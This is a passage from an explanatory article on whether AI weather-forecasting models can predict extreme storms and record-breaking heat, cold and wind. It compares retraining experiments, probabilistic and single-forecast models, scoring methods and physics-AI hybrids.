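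The researchers trained five networks on each set, with different random starting weights. They tested the networks on the 20 storms from 2018–2023 that they treated as Category 5, meaning those whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each network forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

When forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms predicted some strengthening on the first day, but it then slowed sharply, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When forecasts began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, these networks predicted that it would weaken, so their predictions again returned toward values common in the training data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all 255 forecasts from the networks trained on the full dataset fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late.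 Without strong storms in training, every forecast stayed above 980 hPa for five days, which would have led a forecaster to expect a moderate Category 3 storm.

The random set controls for the amount of data. Removing the strong storms also removed a quarter of the training samples, which might have harmed the forecasts by itself. The random set was just as small and had the same mix of seasons but kept every strong storm, and networks trained on it did about as well as those trained on all the data. The missing storms therefore caused the failure.

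Ordinary tests would not have revealed this problem, because the networks trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, tropical weather and storms of Category 1 and 2. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well, since a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not themselves rare.

The training data for these networks did include low pressures. Pressure in winter storms outside the tropics often falls below 988 hPa, and the researchers left those storms in the data. But winter storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones draw it from the heat released when water vapor condenses. Pressure and wind are also much more loosely related in winter storms. As with the drugs tested only one at a time, the training data contained the individual values but not the combination.

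Removing strong storms from only one basin did much less harm. The networks forecast strengthening for all the storms tested in that basin, and for 3 of the 13 in the Western Pacific they did about as well as networks trained on the full dataset. Evidently, some of what they had learned from strong storms in other basins carried over. Forecasting a strong storm is therefore extrapolation only if the training data contain no physically similar storm anywhere in the world.

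### A physical check that both models failed

A modeller might suspect that the networks failed because they had not learned the relevant physics. Sun and colleagues checked one law, the gradient-wind balance, which tropical cyclones approximately obey above the layer of air near the ground:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the storm's centre, $V$ the wind speed around it, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ a number for the effect of the Earth's rotation. Suppose the wind blows at 50 metres per second 50 km from the centre, and $f$ is 0.00005 per second. The right side is $0.05+0.0025=0.0525$, and dividing by $g=9.8$ gives a slope for the surface of about 5.4 metres per kilometre.

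The storms in ERA5 satisfied the balance law, but the forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the networks had trained on strong storms. The networks with the full training set still forecast the storms' development fairly well. So violating the law does not explain why only the networks trained without strong storms failed, and a penalty for violating it might not have helped them.

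Newer AI models do better, though on a weaker check. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) studied GenCast and WeatherNext 2, two probabilistic models, which produce an ensemble of many possible forecasts instead of one. In storms from 2025, the rank correlation between the lowest pressure and the strongest wind was −0.84 for GenCast and −0.83 for WeatherNext 2, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis of the weather. The check is weaker because rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so a model whose winds were all 20% too weak would score the same as one with correct winds.

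Both models forecast the storms' locations well but made their winds too weak. For about 90% of the 41 storms scored, WeatherNext 2 gave the observed positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. These results do not contradict those for FourCastNet, because nobody had removed strong storms from the newer models' training data.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

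Researchers can test existing models, without retraining them, on weather that broke local records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues did this worldwide in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). They found the most extreme ERA5 values from 1979–2017 for each calendar month in each land cell outside Antarctica. The weather in 2020 broke these records in 162,751 cases of heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind. A single heatwave can account for many cases because it covers many cells and lasts for days.

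Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models that give a single forecast, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all cases, most of the AI models had lower root-mean-square errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES had lower errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), particularly at short ones. The AI models predicted too few records, and their underestimates grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The results for 2018 were similar. They concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and expected probabilistic models to share it.

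Two studies from October 2026 tested that expectation. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with the ensemble from ECMWF's physics-based system, the IFS. They compared forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead, and again used 1979–2017 as the baseline for records. They also included a version of the IFS ensemble with a standard statistical correction for its past errors.

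| Forecast | Heat records above every ensemble member | Improvement in Brier score over the IFS, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | 39–45% | – |
| IFS ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of a record and $o$ is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not. Lower scores are better.

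Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, went further past the old records. They compared four AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble over land in 2022, two to ten days ahead, with records from 1979–2021. They then raised the threshold in steps based on local variability, measured for each calendar month as the standard deviation of that month's extreme from year to year. Their main score adds up the Brier score over every threshold $z$ beyond a chosen level $u$:

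$$\int_u^\infty\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value up to $z$, $y$ is the observed value, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if $y\le z$ and 0 otherwise. For cold records, the sum runs below the threshold instead. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles compared with the IFS as follows:

| Kind of record | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond it | Observed cases at the deeper level |
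|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% better | 55–62% better | 28 |
| Cold | 34–41% better | 20–42% better | 203 |
| Wind | three models 16–19% better, one 29% worse | three better, one 36.5% worse | 200 |

The advantages shrank at longer lead times. Ten days ahead, two of the three models that did well on wind were slightly worse than the IFS at the deeper level.

### How the kind of forecast changes the verdict

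Part of the disagreement arises because single-forecast AI models, trained on squared error, usually predict the average of the possible outcomes given today's weather. Suppose tomorrow's temperature has a normal distribution with mean 38°C and standard deviation 2°C, and the record is 40°C. The best single forecast by squared error is 38°C, and there is a 16% chance of breaking the record. When the record is broken, the temperature averages 41.1°C, so the forecast is 3.1°C too low on average. On days above 42°C, it is 4.7°C too low on average. Even a perfect forecast of the mean therefore underestimates record temperatures, and the error is larger when the record is broken by a wider margin.

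Van Velthoven et al. and Wessel et al. both make this argument, which removes much of the evidence for a built-in ceiling but does not fully explain why HRES did better. If HRES were a random draw from the same distribution, its root-mean-square error on record days would be 3.8°C, compared with 3.2°C for the forecast of the mean. To do better than the mean, HRES must contain more information about the day, lean towards extremes, or benefit from the data used to evaluate it.

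Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, separated the information in a forecast from its raw values. They used one statistical method to turn each single forecast from the same three AI models and HRES into a probability distribution. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, including at record thresholds. They fitted the method to the same data they scored it on, so a forecaster could not expect quite the same gain on future weather.

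Smoothing is still a fault for anyone who uses the raw forecast. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) tested six single-forecast AI models 10 to 15 days ahead. The AI models beat physics-based models on several standard scores but generally detected fewer heat extremes than the IFS, largely because their forecasts were too smooth.

### How scoring and reference data change it

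Scoring forecasts only on days when a record fell favours those that exaggerate the chance of a record. In the example above, a forecaster who always gives the record a 100% chance has a perfect Brier score of 0 on record days, while one who gives the correct 16% scores 0.71. Over all days, the first scores 0.84 and the second 0.13. Because of this problem, Zhang and colleagues also selected cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes. HRES still did better than GraphCast, though on far fewer cases.

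Scoring all days also has a drawback, because a model can gain most of its advantage on days when no record is set. For heat two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the old record came from cases without a record. At the deeper level, the IFS predicted records about eight times as often as they occurred, so an AI model could beat it by raising fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases that did occur at that level, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the IFS's. The large gains for extreme heat are therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting extreme heat when it occurs. The results for cold are stronger evidence, because at the deeper level all four AI models also improved on the cases that occurred.

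The choice of reference data matters just as much, because nobody measures the temperature in every cell. ERA5 is one estimate, and the starting state of each HRES forecast is another, more detailed one. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES data, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The versions of GenCast and WeatherNext 2 tuned to the HRES data clearly beat the IFS when scored against those data, but were roughly level with it when scored against ERA5. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern.

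The earlier comparison has the same problem, because Zhang and colleagues judged the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against its own data, as is usual. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had lower errors than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES had the lowest errors when its own data was the reference. For observed wind records, HRES had lower errors than the AI models with either reference.

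Weather stations offer a more independent test, although both references use their measurements. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS Brier score for heat records by 10% at a lead time of three days and by 19% at three and a half days. Both systems missed many records entirely, but WeatherNext 2 missed fewer. Of the station records, 50–52% were hotter than any member of the AI ensembles predicted, and 62–63% were hotter than any member of the IFS predicted.

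The November 2026 review by Messori and colleagues concludes that physics-based models keep their advantage on record-breaking events. It excluded preprints, including both October studies. Only a handful of the 73 papers it covers deal with records, and almost all of those test single forecasts. Its conclusion on records therefore rests largely on Zhang and colleagues and a few case studies, and is not evidence against the newer results for probabilistic models.

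The results support using probabilistic AI models to forecast record heat and cold a few days ahead. They are much less informative about extrapolation, because a local record need not be new to a model trained on the whole world. For example, a temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Cairo. Messori and colleagues describe how two AI models forecast Dubai's extreme rainfall of 2024 up to eight days ahead, even though the rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. The researchers who studied the case attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the data, which agrees with the FourCastNet results for single basins.

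### Keeping the equations and learning the rest

A hybrid model uses physical equations for what they describe well and a network for the remainder. In NeuralGCM, the state of the atmosphere $x$ changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\text{physics}(x)+N(x)$$

The first term covers large-scale motion. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) explains that the network $N$ represents processes too small for the grid to resolve and learns from the difference between the physical part's output and ERA5. In an unprecedented state, the equations still apply, but the network has to extrapolate.

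According to *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026), earlier work found that NeuralGCM responded plausibly when researchers warmed the sea surface by 1°C or 2°C, but departed from physical expectations at 4°C. Wessel and colleagues found that it beat the IFS at most thresholds when forecasting temperatures about 1.5 km above sea level, but the difference was not statistically significant for record temperatures. One version of NeuralGCM has grid cells about 310 km wide at the equator, which is too coarse to represent the core of a tropical cyclone.

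Other hybrids connect two complete models. Forecasters can steer the large-scale winds of a physics-based model towards an AI forecast and use the physical model's equations to compute the details. Messori and colleagues describe a Chinese system of this kind that combined the AI model's better storm tracks with the physical model's better storm intensity. Researchers have also used Pangu-Weather's forecast to set the conditions at the boundaries of a regional physics-based model. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, this extended the lead time of useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days to 8.5.

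The simplest hybrid is a statistical correction, like the one Wessel and colleagues applied to the IFS. The correction reduced missed heat records to about the level of the AI ensembles, but it predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred. Messori and colleagues find that hybrids consistently improve on the physics-based model alone. That is easier than beating the best AI ensemble, and they caution that hybrids can do worse in unusual conditions.

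### The experiment that would decide it

Wessel and colleagues suggest retraining AI models with the extreme events removed, as Sun and colleagues did. Repeating the experiment with a probabilistic model such as GenCast would require the same five training sets, including the random control, and several training runs for each. Computing time is a serious obstacle, since the 25 FourCastNet networks took about 700 days on a single graphics processor and newer models take more.

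The main result would be the probability of pressures below 970 hPa predicted by the model trained without strong storms. If the true chance were 10%, an ensemble of 50 independent forecasts would have only a 0.5% chance of containing no such storm. If the ensembles repeatedly stopped near 980 hPa, that would show that predicting a range of outcomes does not solve the problem. If they gave accurate probabilities for both strong and weak storms, the model would have extrapolated. The test has to include storms that stayed weak, because otherwise a model that always predicted a Category 5 storm would pass.

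For heat, a test would have to remove physically similar events from every region, because a model could still learn from heatwaves elsewhere if only the local records were removed. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) applies a related design to a model that generates rainstorms. The researchers withheld the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and had the model generate 32 versions of each.

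A further experiment could train a network with simulated storms in place of the missing ones to see whether this improves its forecasts. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona in a weather model until the simulated storm turned towards the American coast, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Hurricane Sandy's. Their model could not resolve the hurricane's core, so a network trained on such storms might learn the wrong structure.

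Until someone runs these experiments, forecasters can use AI ensembles for a storm's path and the probability of record heat, and a physics-based model for the storm's peak strength. Zhang and colleagues recommend running both kinds of model in parallel. If the two disagree about an event with no close precedent anywhere in the training data, the AI model's good scores on past records are not enough reason to prefer its forecast.
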